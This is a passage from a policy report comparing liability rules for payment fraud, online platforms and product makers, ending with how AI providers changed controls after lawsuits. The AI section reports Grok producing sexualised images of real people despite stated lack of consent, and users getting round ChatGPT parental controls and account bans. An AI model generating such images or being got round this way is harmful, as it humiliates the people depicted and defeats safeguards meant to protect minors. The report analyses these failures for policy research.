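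The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs, and Covered Issuer and Merchant Fraud Losses* describes this as a shift from in-person to remote fraud as chips spread. Hayashi's *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2025) found a weaker pattern for debit cards. On the signature networks, remote fraud rose from $14.30 to $16.90 per $10,000 of remote spending in the two years before the rule and by less than $2 in the two years after, so the rule did not speed up the increase.

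Online shopping was growing fast, which would have raised the dollar amount of remote fraud even if criminals had not changed their methods. The Federal Reserve's survey also recorded a significant rise in the remote fraud rate, but its figures included credit cards. Hayashi offers two reasons why the US avoided the surge that many other countries experienced. Counterfeiting and card theft remained fairly easy in the US, so criminals had less need to move online, and US companies had already adopted tools against online fraud. The first reason implies that displacement was small partly because the control was weak.

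US merchants generally pay for remote fraud, but the loss shifts to the issuing bank if the merchant uses 3D Secure, a system that asks online customers for further proof of identity. Merchants in Australia, the UK and the EU use it widely, but fewer do so in the US. Merchants may fear that the extra step will drive away honest customers. If so, avoiding fraud losses is not always enough to make a company adopt a control that reduces its sales.

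### US limits on liability for unauthorised payments

The refund duty that Anderson described is part of Regulation E, which implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if she reports it later. If she leaves an unauthorised payment on her statement unreported for more than 60 days, there is no limit on what she can owe for later transfers.

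A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary gives the example of writing a PIN on a card, which may be negligent under state law but does not increase what the customer owes. This protection is stronger than that of the UK's reimbursement rule, which lets a bank refuse a refund for gross negligence.

The protection applies only to unauthorised transfers, which the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define as transfers that someone else initiates without the consumer's authority and that bring her no benefit. This includes some transfers made by deception, such as when a caller pretends to be from her bank, persuades her to read out a security code and uses it to take $10,000. But if the caller persuades her to send the money herself, she has initiated the payment, so by this definition she has no right to a refund.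 The mother in the voice-clone example would be in the same position.

The bank's financial incentive changes at the same point. It can save money by detecting a stranger in her account, but the regulation gives it no such reason to question a payment she makes in a panic. The line also gives banks a reason to argue, in doubtful cases, that the customer made the payment.

Consumers can lose money to fraud despite legal limits on their liability. Cardholders bore less than 1.8% of debit card fraud losses in 2011 but 21.8% in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve. The banks' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%, and merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%. Over the same period, fraud grew from $7.80 to $17.60 per $10,000 of debit spending. Hayashi found no change in the law or in network rules between 2011 and 2021 that would explain the cardholders' losses. The cause is unknown, but customers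 may have reported fraud later, or banks may have become stricter about refunds.

### Rules that reach beyond banks

Singapore, the EU and Australia have each extended liability to telecoms companies, online platforms or both, with different conditions for payment.

#### Singapore's ordered duties

Singapore's financial and telecoms regulators proposed a Shared Responsibility Framework in October 2023. According to Malay Mail (2023), they said they knew of no other country whose reimbursement scheme included telecoms companies. The framework took effect on 16 December 2024. Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* notes that the regulators had by then added a duty for banks to watch for fraud.

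An investigator checks the companies' duties in a fixed order, which the regulators call a waterfall:

1. If the bank or payment firm breached any of its duties, it is expected to cover the loss.
2. If the bank met all its duties, the investigator turns to the telecoms company, which is expected to pay if it breached one of its own, such as the duty to filter scam text messages.
3. If both companies met all their duties, the framework gives the victim nothing.

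According to the telecoms regulator, IMDA, the bank comes first because it holds the customer's money and is the last barrier before the money leaves. This order simplifies claims because nobody has to divide the blame, but it weakens the incentive for telecoms companies to prevent losses. Suppose a missing message filter leads to S$10m of losses, and the banks breached a duty in cases worth S$4m. The banks pay that S$4m even though the telecoms company was also at fault, so the telecoms company has reason to install the filter only if it costs less than S$6m.

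As with a safe harbour, a company gains nothing by doing more than the listed duties require. The framework is also limited to unauthorised payments that result from phishing, in which a scammer poses as a legitimate organisation to obtain someone's account details. It would not help the mother, because she sent the money herself to someone who sounded like her son.

The framework's effect on phishing losses is not yet established. Any fall since December 2024 might have other causes, because a bank that met the listed duties before the framework began had little reason to change.

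#### The EU's claims against platforms

The EU's Payment Services Regulation, which negotiators agreed on in November 2025, makes the payment firm liable first and lets it recover some losses from a platform. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a payment firm without suitable anti-fraud measures will be liable for its customer's losses. If a scammer impersonated the firm's staff, the firm must refund the customer in full, provided she reports the fraud to the police and the firm.

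A platform that received notice of the fraudulent content and failed to remove it may then owe the payment firm for the refund. This adds a financial penalty to the notice-based rules that already apply to hosts. Because the payment firm brings the claim, the victim does not have to sue the platform. Banks also handle enough fraud cases to notice when many victims responded to the same advertisement, and they have the money to pursue a claim.

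The platform's liability depends on the bank's, which could produce odd results. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) describes the agreed text as requiring firms to refund losses from authorised scams if the firms failed to take adequate preventive measures. Suppose a platform ignores warnings about a false investment advertisement, and a bank's customers lose €1m. A bank with poor controls must refund them and may be able to claim the money from the platform. A bank with good controls owes no refund, so it has nothing to claim from the platform, which under this rule owes the customers nothing either. The bank's and platform's duties fit together better when the advertisement impersonates the bank, because even a careful bank must then refund its customers.

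The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 5 May 2026 (MLex, *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers*, 2026). The full Parliament and the member states' governments still had to adopt it. Linklaters expected the regulation to apply 21 months after it entered into force (*PSD3 breakthrough*). It would therefore apply from 2028 at the earliest, so it has no results yet.

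#### Australia's reasonable steps

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms from the start. Its six principles are governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* says that three of them require "reasonable steps", and that codes for each sector will specify those steps. In this report's terms, the framework is mainly a negligence rule with detailed guidance and a regulator to enforce it.

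Companies that break the rules face penalties of up to A$50m for each breach, and victims can sue for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin. A regulator can impose the penalties without tracing a particular victim's loss, as with the fines proposed in Florida. All three sectors will share one complaints body, so victims won't have to work out which company to complain about first.

The Australian government has also proposed that companies automatically refund verified scam losses below A$3,000. This would mean strict liability for small losses and something closer to negligence for larger ones. It could give companies a reason to tackle small purchase scams, which one UK firm said it did almost nothing to prevent. It might also encourage fraudsters to keep each theft below the threshold, because victims who expect a refund may check less carefully.

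The framework is taking effect in stages. The government designated the three sectors in May 2026 and published draft codes the same month. Companies had to join the complaints body by 1 September. A first set of rules, dated 31 August, mostly defines terms and exceptions (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). ASIC, the regulator responsible for banks, says on its *Scams Prevention Framework* page that most duties start on 31 March 2027 and that it expects the rest by the end of that year. Measured effects are therefore at least a year or two away.

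### How the evidence ranks

The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence that they affect companies' behaviour or fraud. The ranking does not show which design is best, because an untested rule may still work.

| Rule | Who pays, and when | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US chip-card rule | The shop, if only the bank has adopted chips; otherwise the bank | Rapid adoption; mixed results for counterfeiting; some signs of displacement |
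| UK scam refunds | The two payment firms, half each, for eligible scams | Lower losses to covered scams in the first year; size of the rule's effect uncertain |
| US refunds for disputed withdrawals | The bank, unless it proves customer fraud | Less fraud than in Britain, but no matching rates |
| Singapore's framework | The bank, then the telecoms company, for breach of a listed duty | Not established |
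| EU regulation | The bank, in some cases with a claim against a platform | None; not yet in force |
| Australia's framework | Any covered company that fails to take required steps | None; main duties begin in 2027 |

The chip rule comes first because several independent sources show what companies did and who bore the losses. Merchants' losses on magnetic-stripe payments rose without a matching rise in fraud, so crime alone is unlikely to have driven them to buy terminals. But the evidence is much stronger for the adoption of chips than for a lasting fall in fraud. The UK study provides better evidence about total losses to the scams it covers, but the cause is less certain.

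Anderson's comparison is older and less precise, but it is the only one here that compares banks that had to pay with banks that did not. The British banks reportedly spent more on security and lost more, which is a reason not to treat security spending as proof of care.

Singapore ranks above the EU and Australia only because its rule has been operating long enough to study. Australia's proposed A$3,000 threshold could eventually allow a better test than any of these rules has had. If the government adopts it, researchers could compare companies' efforts to stop scams just below and just above the threshold. They would have to allow for fraudsters who change the amounts they ask for.

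## Studies of platforms and manufacturers when liability changed

Fraud losses are measured in money, so researchers can compare them before and after a payment rule. There is no common measure of the harm done through platforms' services and manufacturers' products, so researchers have counted what they could observe, such as removal requests, advertisements, hateful posts, patents and aircraft accidents. The companies studied include chemical suppliers and gun makers, which are in some ways more like model providers than banks are.

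### Copyright notices and mistaken removals

A host usually loses little by removing lawful material by mistake, but it can lose the copyright safe harbour by ignoring a valid complaint, so it has a reason to comply with doubtful complaints too. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined how common such complaints are. They interviewed and surveyed online services and copyright owners, then drew a random sample from about 108 million removal requests, nearly all of which concerned Google's web search. A separate sample covered Google's image search.

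About 28% of the web-search takedown requests were questionable. About one request in 25 targeted a page that did not match the work the sender named. Others failed to identify the material clearly or targeted a use that might have been lawful. Urban and colleagues found that both people and software made mistakes. In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Karaganis says that human senders were worse on average, but that automation had made the requests too numerous for people to review properly.

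Google was then acting on 97.5% of requests. Out of 100 typical requests, 28 would be questionable and Google would refuse two or three. Even if it refused only questionable ones, it would still grant about 25 of the 28. That figure overstates how much lawful material was lost, because a questionable request can still concern an infringing page, as when a defective notice describes a pirated film badly.

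The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The law did not change while the researchers collected notices, so they could not observe what Google would have removed without a safe harbour to protect. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also objects that the sampled notices went mainly to Google. The 28% figure may therefore not hold for smaller hosts, many of which still handle complaints by hand. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) adds that a complete account would count under-removal, where a company ignores a valid notice.

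### The 2018 sex-trafficking law

In April 2018, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) removed part of Section 230's protection in the United States, which allowed researchers to compare outcomes before and after the change. The act exposed websites to some civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. Operators face up to 25 years in prison if they promote the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly contribute to sex trafficking, and people injured by these aggravated offences can sue for damages.

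The two largest US sites for such advertisements stopped running them before the law took effect. Craigslist removed its personal advertisements on 23 March, two days after the Senate passed the bill. It said it could not accept the new risk without endangering its other services. On 6 April, the Justice Department seized Backpage, the market leader, after charging its founders with money laundering. The president signed FOSTA five days later, so Backpage might well have closed without it.

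The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results three years later in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). It found that prosecutors had brought at least 11 criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who ran such sites, but only one under FOSTA's new offence. Prosecutors said the law was still new and older statutes had worked well. By March 2021, no court had ordered compensation under the new provisions, and a judge had dismissed the only civil suit GAO identified.

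#### Site closures and displacement

In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022) compared 153 US cities in 2017 and 2018. Before the closures, the two sites carried between about 430 and 37,000 sex advertisements a month per 100,000 residents, depending on the city. If losing the sites reduced trafficking or exposed sex workers to more violence, the change should have been largest in the cities that used them most.

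Zeng and colleagues found no effect on prostitution arrests, recorded trafficking cases, murders of women or reported rapes. Total advertising returned to near its earlier level within six months, and sites outside US jurisdiction accounted for about 75% of the growth at the remaining sites. The legal scholar Eric Goldman treats the study as evidence against the law itself in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022).

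The research design does not support so strong a conclusion. The comparison can detect only effects that were larger in cities that had relied more on the two sites. If FOSTA made every remaining website in the country slightly more careful, all the cities would have changed together and the comparison would have missed the effect. The crime data are also weak, since arrests depend on police effort and most trafficking is never recorded. The evidence of displacement is more direct because the researchers counted the advertisements.

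Users had moved in this way once before. In 2010 Craigslist closed its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and GAO reports that buyers and sellers then shifted to Backpage. After 2018 they spread across many sites, including some whose operators had moved their servers abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. Both closures, like the rise in international scams after the UK rule, show that more activity is displaced when users can easily reach a service beyond the law's reach.

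#### Controls at the remaining sites

The closures may have made screening worse. The head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors this market, told GAO that the operators who replaced Backpage might be unable to attract or afford staff who could screen advertisements as Backpage had. Spam and scams increased on those sites. But Backpage's screening was itself a poor safeguard against misuse, since a Senate investigation found that the company deleted words suggesting a child was for sale and then published the advertisements.

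An early draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, gives a more favourable picture of the law. Two surviving sites tightened their terms on trafficking and minors within two months of the law passing. Using customers' reviews, the researchers also found that prices for the youngest group of sex workers rose by 7% to 17% relative to those for older ones. They infer that the law made it harder to sell minors.

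The inference is uncertain. The review site did not let customers list anyone as under 18, so the researchers had to use reviewers' guesses about age to estimate who was youngest. Only about 400 of the 4,730 observations in the main comparison concerned that group. Sellers might also have raised prices because the work had become riskier. And a website can change its terms without checking any advertisements.

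#### Harm to sex workers

Opponents had warned that sex workers would lose their means of finding and screening clients if the sites closed. In *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020), sex workers reported lost income and greater exposure to violence. The survey included 98 people who worked online and a separate group who worked mainly on the street. According to the Daily Dot, the "overwhelming majority" of the street-based group reported no direct effect on their work or safety, which is plausible because they had rarely used the sites.

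The survey was retrospective and its sample was not random. Its results are still compatible with the finding that violent crime did not rise in the most affected cities, because city-wide totals include every reported rape and every murdered woman and could miss a serious increase among a small group that often avoids the police. In a letter, Senator Warren's office described the research as limited and asked the government for the first robust national study.

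*FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) concludes that the law had far more effect on platform policy than in court. Craigslist's reaction fits that account. It charged nothing for personal advertisements, so even a small chance of prosecution outweighed what it earned from them. It closed the whole section instead of looking for the unlawful part, which also shut out people who had used the section to find a date.

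### Germany's network enforcement law

Germany took a different approach in the same year. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The Counter Extremism Project (2019) notes that fines could reach €50 million, but only for a systemic failure to delete illegal content. A platform could be fined for a pattern of ignoring complaints, but not normally for one wrong decision to leave a post up.

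In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed only about 27% of the posts that users reported under the law, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%, according to the companies' own reports. Critics had expected the short deadline to cause mass over-removal. The removal rates were also far below the rate at which Google granted copyright requests, which was 97.5%. The penalty may explain part of the difference, because a fine for systemic failure leaves a company more room to reject a weak complaint. The complaints may also have been weaker, because any user could report a post that merely annoyed them.

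Low removal rates do not rule out over-blocking, because the platforms checked many complaints against their own rules first, and posts removed under those rules could be left out of the count of removals under the law. Facebook's figure is also doubtful because the company received few complaints through a form that was hard to find, and the German authorities later fined it for reporting incomplete numbers.

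Other researchers have measured the law's effect on speech and violence. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* describes one approach, which compares migration-related tweets in Germany with those in Austria, where people speak the same language but were not subject to the law. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* that posts became less hateful and material about refugees less inflammatory. Use of the moderated platforms rose, which suggests that the law did not drive users away.

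Jiménez Durán and colleagues also compared places with different exposure to far-right social media and found that hate crimes against refugees fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure. The effect is small, but this is one of the few estimates of how a platform rule changed harm to third parties outside the platform. Its main weakness is that heavily exposed places may have differed in other ways that also changed around 2018.

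The researchers' views on lawful speech are less settled than the results on hate. Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán say in *Moderating Without Censuring* that the law reduced hatred without harming public debate. But Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, accept that removing posts may distort online discussion, and suggest using language models to soften hateful wording instead. Measuring the tone of the remaining posts cannot settle the matter, because a platform could improve the average tone by deleting angry but lawful criticism.

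The University of Mannheim notes that the German government's 2020 evaluation also lacked the data to judge whether the platforms' decisions to remove or keep posts were correct. An evaluator would have needed a sample of the deleted posts and a lawyer's opinion on each.

### Suppliers of medical-implant materials

Product law offers a case in which the supplier of a general-purpose input faced liability, a position similar to that of a model provider. Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants in the 1980s, made its implants with a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay.

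*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) gives figures that show why other suppliers were alarmed. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost more than $40m. Each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from supplying it. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, as did several other large suppliers. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

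Galasso and Luo use a simple model of the supplier's choice. Suppose that implant makers differ in what they will pay for a unit of material, spread evenly from nothing to $1. If each unit exposes the supplier to an expected liability of *l* dollars, the most profitable price is

p = (1 + l)/2

With no liability, the supplier charges 50 cents a unit and half the makers buy. An expected liability of 40 cents raises the price to 70 cents, and only 30% buy. Once the liability reaches $1, no price covers it and the supplier leaves the market. Makers of safe and dangerous implants then both lose their material.

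#### The fall and recovery in patents

The study compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants, where product failures might themselves have discouraged research. After 1990 the average implant category had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the trend in other devices predicted, which was 36% below the expected 1.54. Patenting of the polymers did not fall, because the suppliers had much larger markets elsewhere.

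Galasso and Luo tested whether research fell because patients had become wary of implants in general, rather than because suppliers had withdrawn. They compared US firms with foreign ones, which sold in the same US market but could buy materials abroad more easily. The fall was much larger among US firms, and records of medical procedures showed no significant drop in the use of implants.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects suppliers of materials and components from suits over finished implants if the input was not defective and the supplier took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. This part of the evidence is weaker because implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered existing ones stronger promises to cover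 their legal costs.

The lost innovation may have cost $4.1bn a year or more, according to a rough estimate in the study. That estimate does not fully count the injuries that patients avoided because fewer new devices reached them. A fall in patents is also a loss only to the extent that the missing products would have been worth having.

#### How far the supplier resembles a model provider

A general model, like a polymer, goes into products that its maker did not design. The provider may earn a few pence from a deployer whose product later causes a large loss. If the deployer is too small to pay for that loss, victims have a reason to sue the provider. A provider that cannot tell safe deployers from dangerous ones may stop serving a whole field, such as medical advice or voice software, and keep the rest of its business.

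The comparison fails because DuPont could not monitor its polymer after the sale or take it back, whereas a provider can monitor a model behind an API and withdraw access. The polymer was also suitable for most of its uses, so DuPont could do little to make the implants safer except refuse to sell it. Liability could therefore only reduce how much DuPont sold, but it could also lead a model provider to improve its consent checks or filters. The polymer is more like downloadable weights, although a developer can at least test those for misuse before releasing them.

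The implants also injured patients because they malfunctioned, not because anyone misused them, and their maker was a known company under government supervision, whereas a scammer hides from the model provider. The 1998 Act would therefore be a poor template for a law protecting providers from liability for misuse, unless that law also required them to use the controls that a chemical supplier lacks. A provider that tuned its model for a particular deployer would arguably fail the Act's test, since it would have helped design the finished product.

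### Small aircraft and the care taken by users

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most product liability claims against makers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old, including planes already built. Lawsuits had helped drive Cessna out of that market and Piper into bankruptcy, partly because thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying.

The 18-year cut-off is useful to researchers because a manufacturer cannot redesign a plane when it reaches that age, so any sudden change in safety then should come from the people who own and fly it. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and compared those above and below the age limit, before and after the Act. They allowed for the gradual effect of age and for differences between models.

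The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 0.08 percentage points, or 11%, from a base of 0.74%. A second test, which followed planes that turned 18 after the Act, produced almost the same estimate. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives the published version's final estimate as 13.6%.

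Owners who could no longer sue retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. Pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok interpret this as moral hazard in reverse, with people taking more care once they bore more of the loss. Some of the benefit came from people flying less, which hurts those who enjoy or depend on flying.

These results give some support to the payment firms' fear that refunds make customers careless. But a pilot controls much of the risk of a crash and could die in one, whereas a mother who hears what sounds like her son's voice on the telephone has few comparable precautions. The study also does not measure whether liability makes manufacturers more careful, because its method depends on the design staying the same. The Act also left makers of new planes liable for the first 18 years.

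### Research spending and product lawsuits

Implant patents fell, but Viscusi and Moore found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) that liability does not generally reduce innovation. They compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s, using the cost of liability insurance as a measure of legal risk. At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. The effect was positive at low to moderate levels of expected liability and negative at very high ones. It was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid claims of defective design.

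The study compared companies at one time rather than before and after a change in law. A company with hazardous and complicated products might need both more insurance and more research, even if neither caused the other. Galasso and Luo cite their own earlier work as stronger support. In that work, medical device patents fell in US states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, apparently because doctors had less reason to demand safer equipment.

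Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020 and compared product categories that faced mass litigation with those that did not. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant became about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the same category. Its rivals in that category also slowed down, but by less.

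This damage was much more limited than in the implant case. It did not spread to other categories, the companies' patenting did not slow, and new products returned soon after the cases ended. Devices that companies introduced during and after the litigation were also safer, judging by later reports of deaths and injuries. One reason for the difference may be that these defendants designed the products and could improve them, whereas DuPont could not redesign Vitek's implant.

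For 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration kept reports of injuries from about 100 kinds of device in a database closed to the public. Galasso and Luo also found that the availability of such reports significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. Companies therefore have a financial reason to resist publishing incident data, much as AI developers may hesitate to record what their own testers find. The main weakness of the safety result is that a lawsuit can change how readily doctors report injuries, so fewer reports may not mean safer devices.

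### The gun makers' shield

Gun makers are the closest match to model providers in one respect, because the harm usually comes from a customer who deliberately uses a working product against someone else. In the late 1990s US cities began suing them for supplying criminals. Congress ended most such suits in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars civil claims against makers and sellers over the criminal misuse of their guns. The main exceptions cover:

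- a seller who supplies a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it;
- a maker or seller who knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and so contributes to the harm; and
- a defect that causes injury in ordinary or foreseeable use, unless someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime.

If Congress gave AI companies a similar shield, the last exception would not help the mother in the voice-clone case. Even if she proved that the missing consent check was a defect, the law would treat the scammer's crime as the sole cause of her loss. The shield therefore comes close to immunity for product design, though the first two exceptions leave companies with some liability for how they sell.

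Courts have allowed some claims through the second exception. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court let families of children killed at Sandy Hook school argue that Remington's advertising broke a state consumer law, and Remington's insurers settled for $73m in 2022. The US Supreme Court was stricter in June 2025, when it unanimously held that Mexico's complaint against Smith & Wesson and other companies did not plausibly show that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales. Mexico had alleged that the makers knew some dealers were supplying drug cartels and failed to stop them.

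#### Evidence on makers' precautions

The evidence on how the shield affected makers' precautions is thin and consists mainly of single cases. In March 2000, under threat of liability from the cities' pending suits, Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to fit locks, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and hold its dealers to a code of conduct. But many of its customers regarded these misuse controls as a betrayal, whereas most bank customers are pleased when their bank blocks scams. Gun owners boycotted the company, its sales fell, and the agreement had little effect.

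The best comparative study concerns gun dealers. In 1998, undercover police in the Chicago area caught shops selling guns to people posing as criminals, and the city sued dealers and manufacturers. Webster and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers on the supply of new guns to criminals*, found that the flow of new guns to Chicago's criminals fell abruptly by about 46%. There was no such change at the time in comparison cities without stings, but similar stings in Gary, Indiana, had no significant effect. The study cannot separate fear of damages from fear of prosecution, and it does not test whether manufacturers changed anything.

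Chicago sued Glock in 2024 over the design of its pistols, alleging that a cheap device could turn them into machine guns and that the company had long known how to prevent this. In October 2025 Glock said it would replace much of its range with a new series. California had just banned the sale of pistols that are easy to convert, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

State laws could provide better evidence. In 2021, New York passed a law that requires gun companies to use "reasonable controls" against unlawful sales and misuse, and several other states have since passed similar laws. Because these laws regulate sales and marketing, plaintiffs can try to use them to sue under the second exception. A researcher could compare how often guns from the same maker reach criminals in states with and without such a law, although guns move easily across state lines.

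### The missing measure of control quality

The platform and product studies agree that the threat of liability can affect companies' behaviour more than any judgment. DuPont won its trials and prosecutors hardly used FOSTA, yet suppliers left the implant market and Craigslist closed its personal advertisements. DuPont and Craigslist each gave up an activity that brought in almost no revenue and that they could not cheaply make safe. Where a company could afford to improve its own product, as the device makers could, liability seems to have encouraged safer design.

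Users who lose a supplier also look for another one beyond the reach of the law. Sex advertisements moved to offshore sites, and foreign implant makers bought from foreign suppliers. A supplier's withdrawal is therefore a poor way to control misuse, because lawful customers are more likely than criminals to give up looking for a replacement.

None of the studies measured how well a company's misuse controls separated wrongdoers from lawful users.

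| Evidence | What researchers counted | What they would need to judge the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notices | Questionable requests | Whether the removed material was lawful |
| FOSTA | Advertisements, arrests, violent crime, prices | How many trafficking advertisements each site caught or missed |
| NetzDG | Hateful posts, hate crimes | Whether deleted posts were illegal |
| Medical implants | Patents and applications for approval | How safe the abandoned products would have been |
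| Small aircraft | Accidents and pilots' precautions | Changes in manufacturers' designs |
| Research spending | Research budgets and insurance costs | Whether the research made products safer |
| Device lawsuits | New products, patents, reported injuries | The same safety data for deliberate misuse |
| Gun dealers | New guns reaching criminals | Lawful buyers refused, and makers' own checks |

The device study comes closest because it measured the safety of later products, but the injuries came from malfunction rather than misuse. A study of misuse controls has to count both the misuse they miss and the honest requests they refuse. If two voice services each stop 90 of 100 attempted scams, but one turns away 50 honest customers and the other 5,000, a study of fraud losses alone would rate them equally. If the first service later began to miss half the scams, a study of refusals alone would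 not show it. To compare the services, a researcher would need a sample of accepted and refused requests from each, and a reliable way to judge which requests were honest.

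## What AI providers have done under legal and commercial pressure

AI companies have tightened their controls several times since 2024, sometimes within weeks of a lawsuit. The evidence that lawsuits caused these changes is mainly dates and public statements, and it is weaker than the comparisons available for chip cards or medical devices. Companies also adopted some controls before any court or statute had clearly made them liable.

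### Changes after lawsuits and scandals

| Episode | Legal event | Change in controls | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and minors | *Garcia* filed in October 2024; judge let it proceed in May 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, announced on 29 October 2025 | Further suits, a federal inquiry, a Senate bill, press reports |
| ChatGPT and minors | *Raine* filed on 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, launched on 29 September 2025 | The same federal inquiry, state attorneys general, press reports |
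| Grok's image editing | *St. Clair* filed on 15 January 2026 | Limits on 9 and 14 January 2026 | Investigations in the UK and California; Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok |
| ChatGPT and reports to police | First victim's suit in March 2026 | New reporting rules, announced in late February 2026 | Canadian ministers, press reports |

Soon after Megan Garcia sued, Character.AI added messages directing users to a suicide helpline, and in December 2024 it introduced a separate model for teenagers. Its strictest measure came a year after the first suit, when it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until the ban took effect, it capped minors' chats at two hours a day, and it promised age checks by an outside company (Particle.news, *Character.AI to Ban Under-18s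 From Open Chat on Nov. 25*).

By then the lawsuits were only one source of pressure on Character.AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had demanded information from it and six other companies in September 2025. Senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own ban. Particle.news also mentions a cease-and-desist letter from Disney about bots that imitated its characters. Character.AI said fewer than 10% of its users were under 18, so its ban probably cost it little revenue, much as Craigslist lost little by closing its free personal ads.

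eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the restriction as in force from 25 November 2025. That confirms the policy but not its effect, since a teenager can lie about their age or switch to another app. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the planned age checks raised questions even as child safety advocates praised the move.

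OpenAI moved faster, launching parental controls 34 days after it was sued. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, filed the lawsuit on 26 August 2025, and OpenAI said the same day that it was planning the controls. The lawsuit may have sped up a project already under way. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours of use, switch off features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. A Washington Post columnist got round the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

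In both cases the person harmed was the user, so they show how providers respond to lawsuits but not how they respond to misuse.

#### Grok and sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January, X limited image editing in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, whom it could identify more easily. On 14 January, it said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

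Ashley St. Clair sued xAI the day after the main restriction, so her suit cannot have prompted the restrictions, although xAI may have expected claims. The UK's communications regulator had opened an investigation two days before the main restriction, and two countries had already blocked the chatbot.

X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images were illegal. This is better evidence of the law's influence than the timing, because a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to vary its controls by jurisdiction. But the laws X faced included criminal offences and regulatory fines, so this does not show that the prospect of paying victims had the same influence.

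Reuters reporters tested the new controls by uploading photographs of themselves and telling Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) later that month, a fall that could easily be chance in samples this small. The earlier flood of sexualised images in Grok's public posts had stopped, so the restrictions probably reduced public humiliation more than the ability to make the images.

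#### Reports to the police

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of its violent content, but had not told the police. After journalists revealed this and Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, OpenAI lowered its threshold for contacting the police and said it would have reported the account under the new rules. The family of a wounded child did not sue until the following month, so publicity and political pressure explain the change better than that suit does.

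OpenAI also found that the shooter had opened a second account after it closed the first. Closing an account is a weak control if the same person can return, and the number of closures would not measure how often that happens.

#### What the dates can establish

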